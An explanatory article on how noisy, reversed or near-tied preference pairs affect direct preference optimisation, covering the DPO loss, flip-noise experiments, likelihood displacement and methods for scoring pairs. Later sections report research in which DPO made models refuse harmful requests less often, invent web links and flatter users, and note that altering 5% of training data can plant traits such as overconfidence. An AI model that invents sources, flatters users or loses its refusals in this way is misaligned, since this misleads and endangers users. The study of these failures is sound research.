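# Reusing noisy or discarded preference data in direct preference optimisation

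## Preference pairs, the DPO loss and why pairs are thrown away

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a language model on preference pairs. Each pair consists of a prompt and two responses, one labelled chosen (better) and the other rejected (worse). Training raises the probability of the chosen response relative to that of the rejected one. *Direct Preference Optimization* (Rafailov, Sharma et al., 2023) introduced the method as a simpler replacement for reinforcement learning from human feedback, and DPO is now among the most common ways to fit a model to human preferences.

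Some preference labels mark the worse response as better, and many separate two responses of nearly equal quality. Developers often delete such pairs before training. Deletion is easy and sometimes helps, but it also discards prompts and responses that someone paid to collect, so a number of researchers have looked for other uses for them.

### Who labels the pairs

The older practice is to ask people which of two responses they prefer. *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) describes how Anthropic collected the dataset now known as HH-RLHF. Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly of 52 billion parameters, and picked one of two responses at each turn. In the helpfulness conversations, they picked the more helpful and honest response. In the red-teaming conversations, they tried to provoke bad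 behaviour and picked the more harmful response, so the response they picked is the worse of the two. The first round produced 44,000 helpfulness and 42,000 red-teaming comparisons. Later rounds, which used stronger models, added 74,000 helpfulness comparisons and only 2,000 red-teaming ones.

Workers could also rate how strongly they preferred the response they chose. Bai and colleagues dropped every comparison with the weakest rating, so HH-RLHF was missing the closest comparisons before anyone trained on it. They treated the rest as binary and gave them equal weight.

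Cui, Yuan and colleagues (2023), in *UltraFeedback*, replaced the crowdworkers with an AI judge. They took 63,967 prompts from six public datasets and collected responses to each from four models, picked at random from 17 that ranged from Alpaca-7B to GPT-4. GPT-4 then scored the four responses side by side, from 1 to 5, on instruction-following, truthfulness, honesty and helpfulness, and wrote a rationale for its scores. This produced 340,025 comparisons. For DPO, the response with the higher rating becomes the chosen one. The ratings also give each pair a rating gap, the difference between its two ratings, which is why so much work on doubtful pairs uses UltraFeedback.

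A reward model can also do the labelling. It is a separate network, trained on existing comparisons, that gives any response a single score. It takes little compute to run, but it makes mistakes. Cui and colleagues' reward model, UltraRM, matched people's preferences in 71.0% of cases, averaged over four datasets.

### From Bradley-Terry to the DPO loss

Reinforcement learning from human feedback takes two steps. Developers first fit a reward model to the preference pairs, then train the language model to earn high reward. The first step needs a theory of how rewards turn into choices, and the usual one is the Bradley-Terry model, from the statistics of paired comparisons. It supposes that each response y to a prompt x has a hidden reward r(x, y), and that the person choosing between responses A and B picks A with probability

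P(A over B) = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)).

Two responses with equal rewards are equally likely to be chosen, and a response whose reward is higher by 2 is chosen 88% of the time. Fitting the reward model means minimising −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected)) over the pairs.

The second step maximises expected reward minus a penalty, β times the Kullback-Leibler divergence, for drifting away from the reference model, a frozen copy of the starting model. That problem has a known solution:

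π*(y|x) = π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β) / Z(x).

Here π*(y|x) is the probability that the ideal model gives to response y, π_ref(y|x) is the reference model's probability, and Z(x) is a sum over every possible response that makes the probabilities add up to one. Z(x) is far too expensive to compute. Rafailov and colleagues saw that nobody has to. Taking logarithms and solving for the reward gives

r(x, y) = β log[π*(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)] + β log Z(x).

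The last term depends on the prompt alone, and Bradley-Terry uses only the difference between two rewards for the same prompt, so the term cancels. Putting the model in training, π_θ, in the place of π* leaves a loss with no separate reward model in it:

loss = −log σ(m), with m = β · { log[π_θ(chosen|x)/π_ref(chosen|x)] − log[π_θ(rejected|x)/π_ref(rejected|x)] }.

The first logarithm is the chosen response's gain in log-probability over the reference model since training began. The second is the same gain for the rejected response. The factor β comes from the penalty. With a smaller β, the model must move further from the reference model to reach a given m. We call m the DPO margin, and some papers call it the implicit reward margin.

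Suppose β = 0.1 and the reference model gives the chosen response in a pair a log-probability of −100 and the rejected one −110. After some training, these become −95 and −125. The chosen response has gained 5 and the rejected one has lost 15, so m = 0.1 × (5 + 15) = 2 and the loss is −log σ(2) = 0.127. The pair's remaining influence on the model depends on its gradient, which is scaled by σ(−m), here 0.119. At the start of training, every pair has m = 0, a loss of 0.693 and a factor of 0.5. If the model comes to rank a pair against its label, with m = −2, the loss is 2.127 and the factor is 0.881. The pairs that the model gets "wrong" therefore have the most influence, which helps when the label is right but does harm when it is reversed. However, Rafailov and colleagues found that a naive version without this weighting could make the model degenerate.

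The margin fixes only the difference between the two log-probabilities. If they had fallen to −105 and −135, m would again be 2, even though the chosen response would have become less likely than at the start. Researchers call this joint fall likelihood displacement, and it comes up again in arguments about near-identical responses.

The loss also contains no measure of how much better the chosen response is. If many people labelled the same pair and a share p of them favoured one response, the average loss would be lowest at m = log(p/(1 − p)), which is about 0.2 for a 55–45 split. But most datasets hold only one label per pair, and with one label the loss keeps falling as m grows, no matter how evenly a larger group of labellers would have split. The loss therefore treats a pair with a superb answer and a useless one the same way as a pair with two good answers.

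### The kinds of doubtful pair

In a reversed pair, the worse response is marked as chosen. Some pairs are reversed because annotators are careless or do limited checking. Bai and colleagues did not expect their crowdworkers to verify facts, and noticed that the workers often preferred responses containing web links that did not work. AI judges are also fallible. In *Whose Gold?*, Jha (2026) gave three open-weight judges the same comparisons with the responses in both orders, and the judges reversed their verdicts on 44.6%, 24.5% and 23.7% of items.

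In a small-margin pair, the two responses are so close in quality that the label gives little information about which is better. Gao, Alon and Metzler (2024), in *Impact of Preference Noise on the Alignment Performance of Generative Language Models*, point out that annotators usually cannot declare a tie, so even an indifferent annotator has to mark one response as chosen and the other as rejected.

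A pair can be labelled correctly even when both responses are poor. The DPO loss is relative, so it favours a bad answer over a worse one as strongly as a good answer over a bad one. Simulated annotators in robotics include a rater who declines to judge when both options are bad. Gao and colleagues considered that rater unrealistic for text, where such a pair normally goes into the dataset like any other.

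The last kind of pair is labelled correctly but is too hard for the model being trained, for example because the rejected response fails on one subtle step that a small model cannot detect. Whether such a pair is doubtful depends on the model. Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Understanding Valuable Preference Data for Large Language Model Alignment*, estimated how much each of 5,000 UltraFeedback pairs helped two small models on held-out pairs, and concluded that a pair that helps one model may harm another. If they are right, cleaning the dataset in advance cannot settle which pairs belong in it.

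Sorting real pairs into these kinds is much harder than defining them. A reversed pair would produce a strongly negative DPO margin late in training, and so would a correct but difficult one. A tiny rating gap may mean that both responses are equally good, that both are equally bad, or that the judge misrated one of them. Zhang and colleagues describe the pairs at the bottom of their ranking as likely to be "noisy or ambiguous", but the ranking doesn't distinguish noisy pairs from ambiguous ones. A filter that applies a threshold to a single score therefore removes these different kinds of pairs together.

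Annotators sometimes disagree because their preferences really differ, and it would then be arbitrary to treat either side's label as reversed. *A Survey of Direct Preference Optimization* (Liu, Fang and colleagues, 2025) calls these differences heterogeneity and lists them as a separate problem from noise and from pairs that are hard to distinguish. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examined HelpSteer2, a dataset in which three to five people rated each pair, and found that they disagreed about which response was better, with more than slight preferences involved, on 24% of examples.

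### How common they are

No one can directly count the reversed pairs in a large dataset, so the usual evidence is how often two labellers agree. When annotators must choose one of two responses, they tend to agree a little more than 70% of the time. Agreement was 72% in *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (2020) and 72.6% among the annotators for *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022). *WebGPT* (2021) reported 73%, counting a neutral verdict against a firm one as half an agreement. Agreement was lower for HH-RLHF, where Anthropic's researchers agreed with their crowdworkers about 63% of the time.

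Agreement falls as comparisons get harder. In the summarisation work, researchers agreed with each other on about 65% of the hardest comparisons and 80% of the easiest, and on about 95% after discussing the cases. In their human study, Rafailov and colleagues found 65% agreement when the two systems were closely matched and 87% when one was clearly weaker.

The flip rate, the share of pairs that are reversed, can't be found by subtracting the agreement rate from one. If a right answer exists and two labellers err independently at the same rate e, they agree with probability (1 − e)² + e², so 72% agreement corresponds to an error rate of about 17%, not 28%. Assuming independence is probably generous, since people share blind spots. Gao and colleagues give a higher estimate, that 20–40% of pairs are noisy, based on published comparisons in which people, AI judges and reward models served as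 labellers. They count a label as noisy when it differs from a ground truth such as an expert's preference, so their estimate depends on how reliable the experts are.

Expert preference labels are noisy. Jha used MultiPref, a set of 10,461 comparisons, each labelled by two crowdworkers and two screened experts, with ties allowed. The two experts gave different answers on 50.1% of items. On the 2,885 items where each group was unanimous, experts and crowdworkers still chose opposite winners 9.2% of the time, which Jha regards as a lower bound because unanimous items are the easy ones. The groups disagreed at least as often when the two models that wrote the responses differed widely in overall quality, so removing pairs from closely matched models would not have removed the disagreement.

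AI judges look more consistent than people on some measures. In *TaP* (2025), a study of automated preference data, AI judges agreed with each other more than 90% of the time, compared with nearly 80% for people. But AI judges may share the same biases, so their agreement is weak evidence of accuracy. For UltraFeedback, Cui and colleagues had three students compare 400 response pairs drawn from the dataset and three test sets, with ties allowed. GPT-4 matched an individual student 59.7% of the time, and the students matched each other 55–58% of the time. Guessing would give 33%.

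Near-ties are easier to count, at least by the judge's own ratings. Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, plotted the rating gaps in a 61,000-pair version of UltraFeedback and found that about half were below 1.0. A filter that discarded those pairs would remove about half the dataset, while one with a cutoff of 0.5 would remove 7,387 pairs, roughly 12%.

### Drop the pair, or use it differently

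Most experiments on this question use the same few benchmarks, all with an AI model as judge. AlpacaEval 2 compares a model's answers with those of a baseline model. Its main figure, the length-controlled win rate, is the share of comparisons the model wins after an adjustment for the judge's bias toward long answers. Arena-Hard also gives a win rate against a baseline, on prompts selected for difficulty. In MT-Bench, the judge grades answers in two-turn conversations on a ten-point scale, and the grades are averaged. Pang and colleagues report that ordinary DPO raised LLaMA-3-8B's length-controlled win rate from 3.73% to 9.37% and its MT-Bench score from 4.82 to 5.94.

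The case for dropping small-margin pairs rests partly on results like those of another experiment by Pang and colleagues. They drew 5,000 pairs from each of three bands of rating gap in UltraFeedback and trained the same model on each set with DPO. Win rates on AlpacaEval 2 fell as the gap narrowed. The common explanation is that two nearly identical responses give unstable gradients and encourage likelihood displacement. But the experiment compared equal numbers of small-gap and large-gap pairs, so it shows that small-gap pairs are less useful for DPO, not that a developer who already has the large-gap pairs gains by deleting the rest. Pang and colleagues also cite earlier work in which removing difficult pairs hurt DPO on tests of trustworthiness.

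A developer who keeps a doubtful pair can reduce its effect on the loss, swap its labels, relabel it, replace its responses, or train on the chosen response alone by supervised fine-tuning, which teaches a model to reproduce a given text without comparing it to another. Each option relies on a guess about what is wrong with the pair. Swapping the labels fixes a reversed pair but corrupts a correctly labelled one that is merely hard. Fine-tuning on the chosen response suits a near-tie between good answers but does damage when both are poor.

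## What wrong and ambiguous labels do to a model trained with DPO

The harm a doubtful pair does depends partly on how the model already ranks the two responses. One step of DPO training on a single pair changes the model's parameters in proportion to

β · σ(−m) · { ∇ log π_θ(chosen|x) − ∇ log π_θ(rejected|x) }.

The part in braces is the direction that most quickly makes the chosen response more likely relative to the rejected one, and the factor σ(−m) scales the step. In the earlier example, this factor was 0.119 at m = 2, where the model ranks the pair in line with its label, and 0.881 at m = −2, where it ranks the pair against its label. The second pair therefore produces a step about seven times as large, if the parts in braces are of similar size.

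### Why reversed pairs gain influence during training

The factor depends only on m, so it is the same whether the model has misranked a correctly labelled pair or correctly ranked a pair whose label is reversed. In the second case, training pushes hard to undo what the model has learned.

The problem grows as the model improves. At the start all pairs have the same factor, and the correct pairs prevail because there are more of them. Suppose a fifth of a large group of similar pairs are reversed, and training has brought the correct ones to m = 2 and the reversed ones to m = −2. The correct pairs then have a combined pull of 0.8 × 0.119 = 0.095, while the reversed ones have 0.2 × 0.881 = 0.176, nearly twice as much. The margin therefore shrinks until the two pulls cancel, at log(0.8/0.2) = 1.39. With 40% of the pairs reversed, they cancel at 0.41.

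Random reversals weaken a preference without changing its direction, provided they affect fewer than half the pairs. *ROPO* (2024) contains a general proof. If an ideal model trained on clean labels prefers response A with probability P, randomly flipping a share η of the labels changes that probability to P + (1 − 2P)η. At a flip rate of 20%, a 90% preference falls to 74% and a 55% preference to 53%. The second drop is smaller, but sampling error in a small dataset can easily hide a 53% preference.

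The formula describes the best fit to the noisy labels. A large model trained for long enough on a finite dataset can also memorise individual reversed pairs.

### How much random flips cost

To measure the effect of wrong labels, researchers swap the labels on a known share of pairs and then train as usual. *Towards Robust Alignment of Language Models* (Wu, Xie and colleagues, 2024) did this with Pythia-2.8B on HH-RLHF, mainly to test a modified loss called Dr. DPO. Plain DPO's preference accuracy, the share of held-out pairs in which the trained model has a positive DPO margin, was 63.63% with no added flips, 62.27% with 10%, 61.28% with 20%, 58.54% with 30% and 55.23% with 40%. Accuracy fell by 2.4 points over the first 20 points of added noise and by 6.1 over the next 20. In comparisons judged by GPT-4, the model's win rate against the dataset's chosen responses fell from 54.36% with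 no added flips to 49.00% with 40%.

These figures probably understate the damage, because HH-RLHF was noisy to begin with. *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?* (Im and Li, 2025) cites estimates that 25–30% of the dataset's labels are noisy. If a quarter of the training labels were already reversed, swapping 40% at random would raise the share of reversed labels to 45%, close to the 50% expected from random labelling. If a quarter of the test labels were also wrong, and their errors were unrelated to the model's, a measured accuracy of 63.63% would correspond to a true accuracy of about 77%, and 55.23% to about 60%. The true loss would then be about 17 points, twice the measured loss. The assumption of unrelated errors is doubtful for near-ties, but noise in a test set generally makes good and bad models look more alike than they are.

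Wu and colleagues saw more direct evidence that wrong labels cancel the effect of correct ones when they trained GPT-2-large to control the sentiment of film reviews. With 10% or 30% of labels flipped, the model moved away from the reference model more slowly over one epoch, and its reward also rose more slowly. Lowering β did not make up for flipping 40% of the labels. *Provably Robust DPO* (2024) also reports a significant drop in plain DPO's performance at high flip rates.

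Im and Li studied when a model should be able to withstand this kind of noise. They bounded how often a model trained with any of a family of losses that includes DPO would rank a new pair wrongly. Their analysis covers only a limited number of training steps, while the loss is still within a constant factor of its starting value, because developers usually stop fine-tuning well before convergence. It also simplifies the data considerably by assuming that the prompts fall into two clusters in the model's internal representation, and that the correct answer is one token for the first cluster and another for the second.

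In this setting, when the clusters are tight and well separated, noise does almost no harm until the flip rate ε reaches a threshold. That threshold is one half minus a term that shrinks roughly as √(log N/N), where N is the number of pairs. Above it, the error rate climbs towards 50%, approximately linearly when ε is close to one half. When the clusters overlap more, the number of pairs needed to stay accurate grows at least as fast as 1/(1 − 2ε)², ignoring logarithmic terms. By that formula, a dataset with 20% flips needs about 2.8 times as many pairs as a clean one, and one with 40% flips needs 25 times as many.

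Im and Li then trained Llama-3.1-8B on Anthropic's persona data, where the model has to say whether it agrees with a given statement. They raised the flip rate from 0 to 50% in five-point steps and averaged ten runs. Accuracy held up to a higher flip rate for statements about willingness to make acausal trades than for statements about a desire to remove safety precautions. The first set was well separated in the model's representation, but the second was not. An instruction-tuned version of the same model separated both sets better and withstood more noise. The smaller Llama-3.2-3B did worse on both counts.

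They also tested ambiguity by drawing each label with a probability that depended on the true reward gap, rather than flipping every label with the same probability. Errors therefore fell mostly on close pairs. The results followed much the same pattern as with uniform flipping, so a set of near-ties labelled almost at random has a similar effect on ranking accuracy to a set with a high flip rate.

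It is uncertain how far this carries over to ordinary chat data, because a one-token verdict on a statement is far easier to learn than which of two long answers is better. "Separation" here also means the distance between two kinds of prompt, so a large rating gap between two responses does not imply high separation. Im and Li suggest measuring separation before training and using a noise-resistant loss if it is low. This seems sensible, but they did not test any such loss in their experiments.

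### When the chosen response becomes less likely

Ranking accuracy can also hide the damage from likelihood displacement, in which the preferred and rejected responses both become less likely. The lost probability shifts to other responses, and whether this is harmful depends on what those responses are.

In *Unintentional Unalignment*, Razin, Malladi and colleagues (2024) produced the effect by training on one prompt at a time, using the same kind of agree-or-disagree prompt with a single token as each response. When OLMo-1B was trained to prefer "No" over "Never", the probability of "No" fell from 0.85 to as low as 0.01, averaged over ten runs, and much of the lost probability went to "Yes". In Gemma-2B, the probability of "No" fell from 0.65 to 0.44, and tokens that mean yes again gained probability. The labels in these experiments were reasonable. When the two responses had opposite meanings,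 as with "Yes" over "No", the chosen token still lost probability, but mainly to variants of itself such as "yes".

A language model summarises the text so far in a vector, the hidden state, and scores each possible next token by taking the inner product of the hidden state with that token's own vector. A DPO step moves the hidden state in the direction of the chosen token's vector minus the rejected token's vector. If the two vectors are similar, most of what they share cancels. The remainder may have little to do with the chosen token's meaning and may be closer to some third token.

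In a made-up example, the preferred token "No" has the vector (1, 1), the rejected token "Never" has (2, −1) and "Yes" has (−1, 1), with starting probabilities of 0.80, 0.05 and 0.15. If the hidden state takes a small step in the direction of "No" minus "Never", which is (−1, 2), while the token vectors stay fixed, the scores of the three tokens change in proportion to 1, −4 and 3. Each token's log-probability changes by its own score change minus the probability-weighted average change, 1.05. "No" therefore loses a little probability and "Yes" gains the most, even though the margin between "No" and "Never" has grown and the DPO loss has gone down. In real training the token vectors move as well, which can offset the drop in the probability of "No", and Razin and colleagues' full analysis includes this.

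For longer responses, they derived the centred hidden embedding similarity (CHES) score. To compute it, they sum the hidden states along each response, take the inner product of the two sums, and subtract the squared length of the chosen response's sum. A high score predicts displacement. To test this, they trained OLMo-1B, Gemma-2B and Llama-3-8B on sets of 512 UltraFeedback pairs from five points in the CHES ranking. The higher the scores in a set, the more the log-probability of the chosen responses fell, and in the lowest-scoring sets it rose. Edit distance, which counts differences in the text, did not predict displacement, although earlier work had suggested it would.

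A small rating gap is at best an indirect sign that a pair will cause displacement, which complicates the usual argument that small-margin pairs cause it. Two good answers can have equal ratings and quite different hidden states, while a correct solution and a copy with one wrong digit may have a large rating gap and almost identical hidden states. Length also matters, because the CHES score tends to be higher when the rejected response is longer than the chosen one.

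Displacement can make a model refuse fewer unsafe prompts after training meant to make it refuse more. Razin and colleagues had Llama-3-8B-Instruct and Gemma-2B-IT each write two answers to unsafe prompts from SORRY-Bench, a test of refusals, and marked refusals as better than compliance. In over 70% of cases both answers were refusals, and a reward model chose the preferred one. After training on these pairs, Llama's refusal rate on the training prompts fell from 74.4% to 33.4%, and Gemma's from 80.5% to 54.8%, with similar falls on held-out prompts.

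Breaking the ties at random gave similar results. The trouble with these pairs came from training the model to prefer either refusal over the other, so relabelling them would not have helped. Training only on the 5% of pairs with the lowest length-adjusted CHES scores prevented the fall. Adding a supervised fine-tuning term to the loss also prevented it, but raised refusals less. Razin and colleagues note that DPO often improves general instruction-following, so displacement may usually be harmless there. They could detect the harm in this case because an answer to an unsafe prompt either refuses or complies, whereas it is much harder to tell which responses gained probability when the prompt is an ordinary question.

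### Errors that do not average out

Labellers' mistakes often depend on the content of the responses, unlike the errors in flip experiments, which reverse the labels of randomly chosen pairs. Suppose a judge follows the Bradley-Terry model but adds 1 to the reward of whichever response is longer. When the shorter response is better by 0.5, the judge picks the longer one 62% of the time. Most labels in that group are reversed, even if the flip rate across the whole dataset is modest, and collecting more labels from this judge would only teach the model the wrong preference more precisely. A consistent bias is most harmful on pairs whose rewards are close. When the shorter response is better by 3, the judge picks the longer one only 12% of the time.

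Some biases are easy to turn into random noise. The AI judges in Jha's experiment often changed their verdicts when the two responses swapped places, but shuffling the order makes position unrelated to anything in the text. Shuffling doesn't help with biases related to length or formatting, because these are part of the response itself and the model can learn to produce them. Im and Li's guarantee assumes that errors occur independently, and they expect a higher error bound if the errors are arranged in the worst possible way.

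A misleading pattern can also arise when every label is correct. In *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models*, Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues (2025) built nine datasets. In some, the better response also had an irrelevant feature. For example, the correct answer to a question about a document contained a date and the wrong answer did not. Others were artificially narrow, such as arithmetic problems whose answers all lay between 1 and 5. Each dataset had two versions, with the misleading pattern in either 10% or 90% of the pairs. The team trained Llama models of 3, 8 and 70 billion parameters on each version with DPO, supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and KTO, a method that learns from responses individually marked good or bad. They tested the resulting 162 models on wider ranges of questions than those in training.

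No method was best on every task. On most of the document questions, SFT often scored about 0.40–0.48, against 0.30–0.34 for DPO and KTO. Shuieh and colleagues suspect that copying the whole correct answer teaches a model to use the document, while comparing two answers makes it focus on whichever token differs between them. On arithmetic, DPO and KTO did better than SFT at both levels of contamination. Accuracy on instructions with constraints was low in almost every setting. Raising the contamination from 10% to 90% sometimes hurt performance badly, especially when every contaminated document question had "no answer" as its chosen response, but in several settings it made little difference or helped.

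The study had no uncontaminated condition, so we can't tell how much of the gap between SFT and DPO came from the misleading features. The gap was already there at 10% contamination, and some of it may reflect which method suits which task. The changes between 10% and 90% are better evidence, but they are mixed. The experiment does show a limit of cleaning data by label, because no pair in the date example is reversed and even a perfect search for reversed pairs would find nothing to remove.

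### Harmful and false responses marked as chosen

Experiments on synthetic datasets don't show what happens in a real one. In June 2026 Goodfire, a company that sells tools for inspecting models and their training data, published a study of Dolci, the dataset of about 260,000 preference pairs that the research institute Ai2 used to train its Olmo models. *Anatomy of Post-Training* (Bhalla, Loeffler et al., 2026) gives the technical account, and Goodfire's *Predictive Data Debugging* describes more of the examples.

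The method starts by running the dataset through the model before any DPO training. A sparse autoencoder, a second network that breaks the model's internal activity into features people can often interpret, records which features are active on each response. Bhalla and colleagues grouped related features and looked for groups that were more active on chosen responses than on rejected ones in particular parts of the dataset. They predicted that DPO would strengthen these groups, then trained Llama-3.1-8B and compared its answers before and after. Predictions for features across the dataset closely matched the observed changes (R² = 0.9). Predictions tied to particular kinds of prompt were less accurate (R² = 0.58), partly because many of those kinds made up only about 0.1% of the data. The prompts for this check came from Dolci itself, so the results are weak evidence of how well the method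 would predict behaviour on unfamiliar prompts.

Some of what the model learned from Dolci was cosmetic, such as using more bold text, tables and emoji, but some was wrong. When users asked for resources on sensitive topics, the trained model gave many more web links, and almost all the links that the researchers inspected were invented. In 2022, Anthropic's crowdworkers had also favoured responses with broken links. The trained model praised users who asked nonsensical but profound-sounding questions about physics, whereas the earlier version had answered neutrally. Scores on general tests of sycophancy barely changed, so a developer relying on them would have missed this.

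The most serious finding was that models from 7 to 70 billion parameters refused harmful requests less often after DPO. Dolci contains prompts that wrap a harmful request in fiction, for example by asking the model to play a rogue AI looking for a drug dealer. In many of these pairs, the chosen response plays along and the rejected one refuses. The models also refused fewer harmless requests, which is an improvement, so part of the change was a general drop in refusals. For the 70-billion-parameter model, Goodfire's post names the dataset as Tulu 3, while the paper names Dolci.

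Whether these pairs are reversed depends on what the label was meant to measure. A judge asked which response better follows the user's instructions would be right to prefer the one that complies, but a developer who wants the model to refuse would consider that label wrong. Noise estimates based on agreement between labellers can miss such pairs, because labellers given the same instructions may all agree.

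The fall in refusals resembles the one that Razin and colleagues found, but it comes from different pairs. In their experiment, the chosen responses were mostly refusals, yet the model became less likely to refuse. In many of Dolci's unsafe pairs, the rejected response is a refusal, so DPO lowers its probability by following the labels. Swapping the labels might therefore help with Dolci's pairs, but it would do nothing for a pair of near-identical refusals.

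Goodfire has a commercial interest in these results, but it supported them with interventions as well as correlations. It reports that after DPO on a corrected version of the dataset, a model again refused a request about illegally modifying a handgun, which was framed as research for a thriller. In separate work on the older OLMo 2 models, Goodfire compared checkpoints before and after DPO and found another harmful behaviour that no one had planted. Models' sensitivity to preference data also makes deliberate poisoning possible. Bhalla and colleagues could instil traits such as overconfidence by altering 5% of the data in both SFT and DPO.

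Removing the pairs that reward a behaviour does not always remove the behaviour. One cluster in Dolci consisted of requests for fan fiction in which characters pass gas in a pond and the fish die. The chosen responses contained the scene and the rejected ones were refusals. When Bhalla and colleagues filtered questionable fan fiction out of the DPO data, the model still became somewhat more likely to write it. They found a much larger cluster of similar examples in the earlier SFT data, and suggest that other DPO pairs amplified a tendency the model already had. Of the four prompt-specific behaviours they tried to suppress, only the invented links declined by a statistically reliable amount, and they remained more common than before DPO.

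## How a preference pair is scored

Developers look for damaging pairs by computing a score for every pair, since a dataset may hold 60,000 of them, too many to read. They then drop, reweight or relabel the pairs at one end of the ranking. Some scores depend only on the two responses. Others also depend on the model being trained, so the same pair can rank high for one model and low for another.

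The scores often disagree. In one invented pair, for example, the prompt asks how many days there are from 3 March to 10 April. The response labelled chosen is a neat 90-token explanation that arrives at 37. The response labelled rejected is the correct answer, "38 days.", in four tokens. The labels are therefore reversed, but nothing in the dataset marks this.

### Rating gaps and reward-model margins

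The rating gap is s(chosen) − s(rejected), where s is the rating from the annotator or AI judge. UltraFeedback already contains the ratings, so computing the gap takes one subtraction per pair. HH-RLHF has no GPT-4 rating for each response, and buying ratings can be expensive. *SeRA* (Ko, Dingliwal and colleagues, 2025) cites a project whose GPT-4 annotations cost $34,000.

When the ratings also determine the labels, the gap can't be negative, so it can't be used to detect reversed pairs. A judge that consistently overrates long answers will give many reversed pairs a large gap. If the judge gave the two answers about dates ratings of 4.5 and 4.0, a filter with a cutoff of 1.0 would correctly drop the pair, but for being a near-tie rather than for being reversed.

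The reward-model margin is r(chosen) − r(rejected), where r is the score from a separate reward model. Computing it takes one pass of that model over each response, with no training. The margin is negative when the reward model disagrees with the label, but some researchers take the absolute value, which hides the disagreement. The units are arbitrary, so a margin of 3 from one reward model may mean less than a margin of 1 from another.

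Reward models are also unreliable on unfamiliar kinds of data. In *Less is More*, Deng, Zhong and colleagues (2025) used the model that ranked best for its size on RewardBench, a standard test of reward models. On HH-RLHF, training on the 2,000 pairs with the largest margins gave a win rate of 82.25%, no better than the 84.25% from 2,000 random pairs. They also found that pairs with a wide margin under one reward model could be ambiguous under another with similar RewardBench results.

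A reward model that rewards length and layout might give the pair about dates a margin of +3.0. A filter that keeps pairs with large margins would then keep it.

### DPO margins

The DPO margin m is computed using the model being trained, so it needs no outside judge. It is useful only after some DPO training, because every pair's margin starts at zero. Scoring a pair then takes four forward passes, since the trained model and the reference model must each process both responses.

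Ko and colleagues built their method, SeRA, on this margin. They leave out the factor β, which doesn't change the ranking. Training runs for three rounds, and the model from each round becomes the reference model for the next. The first round uses every pair. Each later round keeps the 70% of the original pairs with the largest margins and replaces the rest with pairs of responses the model wrote.

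By the third round there are two earlier rounds to draw on, and SeRA scores each response by a weighted average of its gains in them:

0.7 × (log-probability gained in round 2) + 0.3 × (log-probability gained in round 1).

A pair's score is the chosen response's average minus the rejected response's average. Averaging reduces the effect of any bias the model picked up in a single round.

The argument for keeping pairs with large margins is that neural networks tend to learn broad patterns first and memorise exceptions later, so after a short run, a pair whose label contradicts the rest of the data should still have a low or negative margin. Ko and colleagues found some support for this when they trained TinyLlama (1.1 billion parameters) on UltraFeedback. They compared selecting pairs by margin, by GPT-4 rating, by the reference model's log-probability, and not at all. With margin selection,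 the trained model's implicit rewards tracked GPT-4's ratings as well as with any alternative and were the least related to response length.

Margins may become less useful for detecting reversed pairs over a long training run. Deng and colleagues trained a model only on the pairs with the most negative margins and found that the loss fell as quickly as it did on the pairs with the most positive margins. Once a model has memorised a reversed pair, the pair has a positive margin and can no longer be detected by its score. Correct pairs also get low margins if they are hard. If the model has wrongly learned to prefer long answers, the pairs that could correct this preference will get low margins too.

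Suppose the starting model gives the wrong answer, 37, a log-probability of −90 and the correct answer, 38, a log-probability of −8. After a short run with β = 0.1, these become −96 and −2. The chosen response, 37, has lost 6 and the rejected one, 38, has gained 6, so m = 0.1 × (−6 − 6) = −1.2. SeRA would score the pair −12 and almost certainly drop it.

A small model can score preference pairs for a larger one. Deng and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B on 2,000 random pairs and used its margins to select data for models of up to 14 billion parameters. The margins from 1-billion- and 3-billion-parameter versions of Llama were strongly correlated.

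### Held-out loss and changes in margin

One way to prevent memorisation from hiding a bad label is to score each pair with a model that has never trained on it. This score is the held-out DPO loss, −log σ(m). To score a whole dataset, a developer can split it in half, train a model on each half, and use each model to score the other half. Training both models takes about as much compute as one full run, and scoring takes the same four passes per pair.

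The loss falls as m rises, so it ranks pairs in the reverse order of the held-out margin. If the pair about dates had m = −1.2 under a model that wasn't trained on it, its loss would be 1.46, compared with 0.69 when m = 0. A developer who treats high loss as a warning would drop the pair. Holding pairs out doesn't help with an error that runs through the whole dataset, because a model trained on either half would learn the same error.

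Ru, Huang and Zhang (2026), in *RMO*, compare margins before and after training. Their margin, δ, is the plain difference log π(chosen|x) − log π(rejected|x), with no reference model. They compute it for the base model and for a proxy, which is a model trained on the full dataset. They delete a pair if

δ_base < 0 and δ_proxy < δ_base.

This requires a complete training run for the proxy and two passes of each model per pair, before the real training begins.

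If the proxy starts from the base model and DPO uses the base model as its reference, then δ_proxy − δ_base = m/β, so δ falls exactly when the DPO margin m is negative. The requirement that δ_base be negative is a further condition, but it is sensitive to length. Each extra token usually lowers a response's total log-probability, so δ_base is nearly always negative when the chosen response is much longer.

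For the pair about dates, δ falls from −82 to −94, and the rule deletes the pair. But suppose the long answer had been correct and a wrong four-token answer had been marked as chosen. The base model would probably give that pair a positive δ, and the rule would keep it however far δ fell during training.

Ru and colleagues then thin out the pairs that still have a small |δ| under the proxy. Their paper gives the probability of keeping a pair as

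0.5 × [1 − tanh((|δ_proxy| − τ)/γ)],

where tanh is a smooth step from −1 to 1, τ sets the cutoff and γ its sharpness. As printed, this does the opposite of what they describe. With τ = 14 and γ = 1, it would keep nearly every pair with |δ| = 10 and almost none with |δ| = 18. The minus sign before tanh is probably a misprint, but anyone implementing the method from the paper should check it.

### Perplexity differences

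Perplexity measures how predictable a text is to a language model, with lower values meaning more predictable text. For a response y of n tokens to a prompt x, it is exp(−log π(y|x)/n). The perplexity difference is the chosen response's perplexity minus the rejected one's. This difference takes two passes of a single model to compute and adjusts for length, unlike δ.

Under the starting model, the long wrong answer about dates has a perplexity of exp(90/90) = 2.7 and the short correct one has exp(8/4) = 7.4, a difference of −4.7. A filter that keeps pairs whose chosen response has the lower perplexity would keep this pair. After the short DPO run, the perplexities are 2.9 and 1.6, so the same filter would drop it.

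The main weakness of perplexity, as the example shows, is that a fluent mistake is often more predictable than a terse correct answer. Training can make the score more useful. Liu and colleagues' PerpCorrect method trains a proxy model on clean and noisy pairs, then uses perplexity differences to find labels that need correcting.

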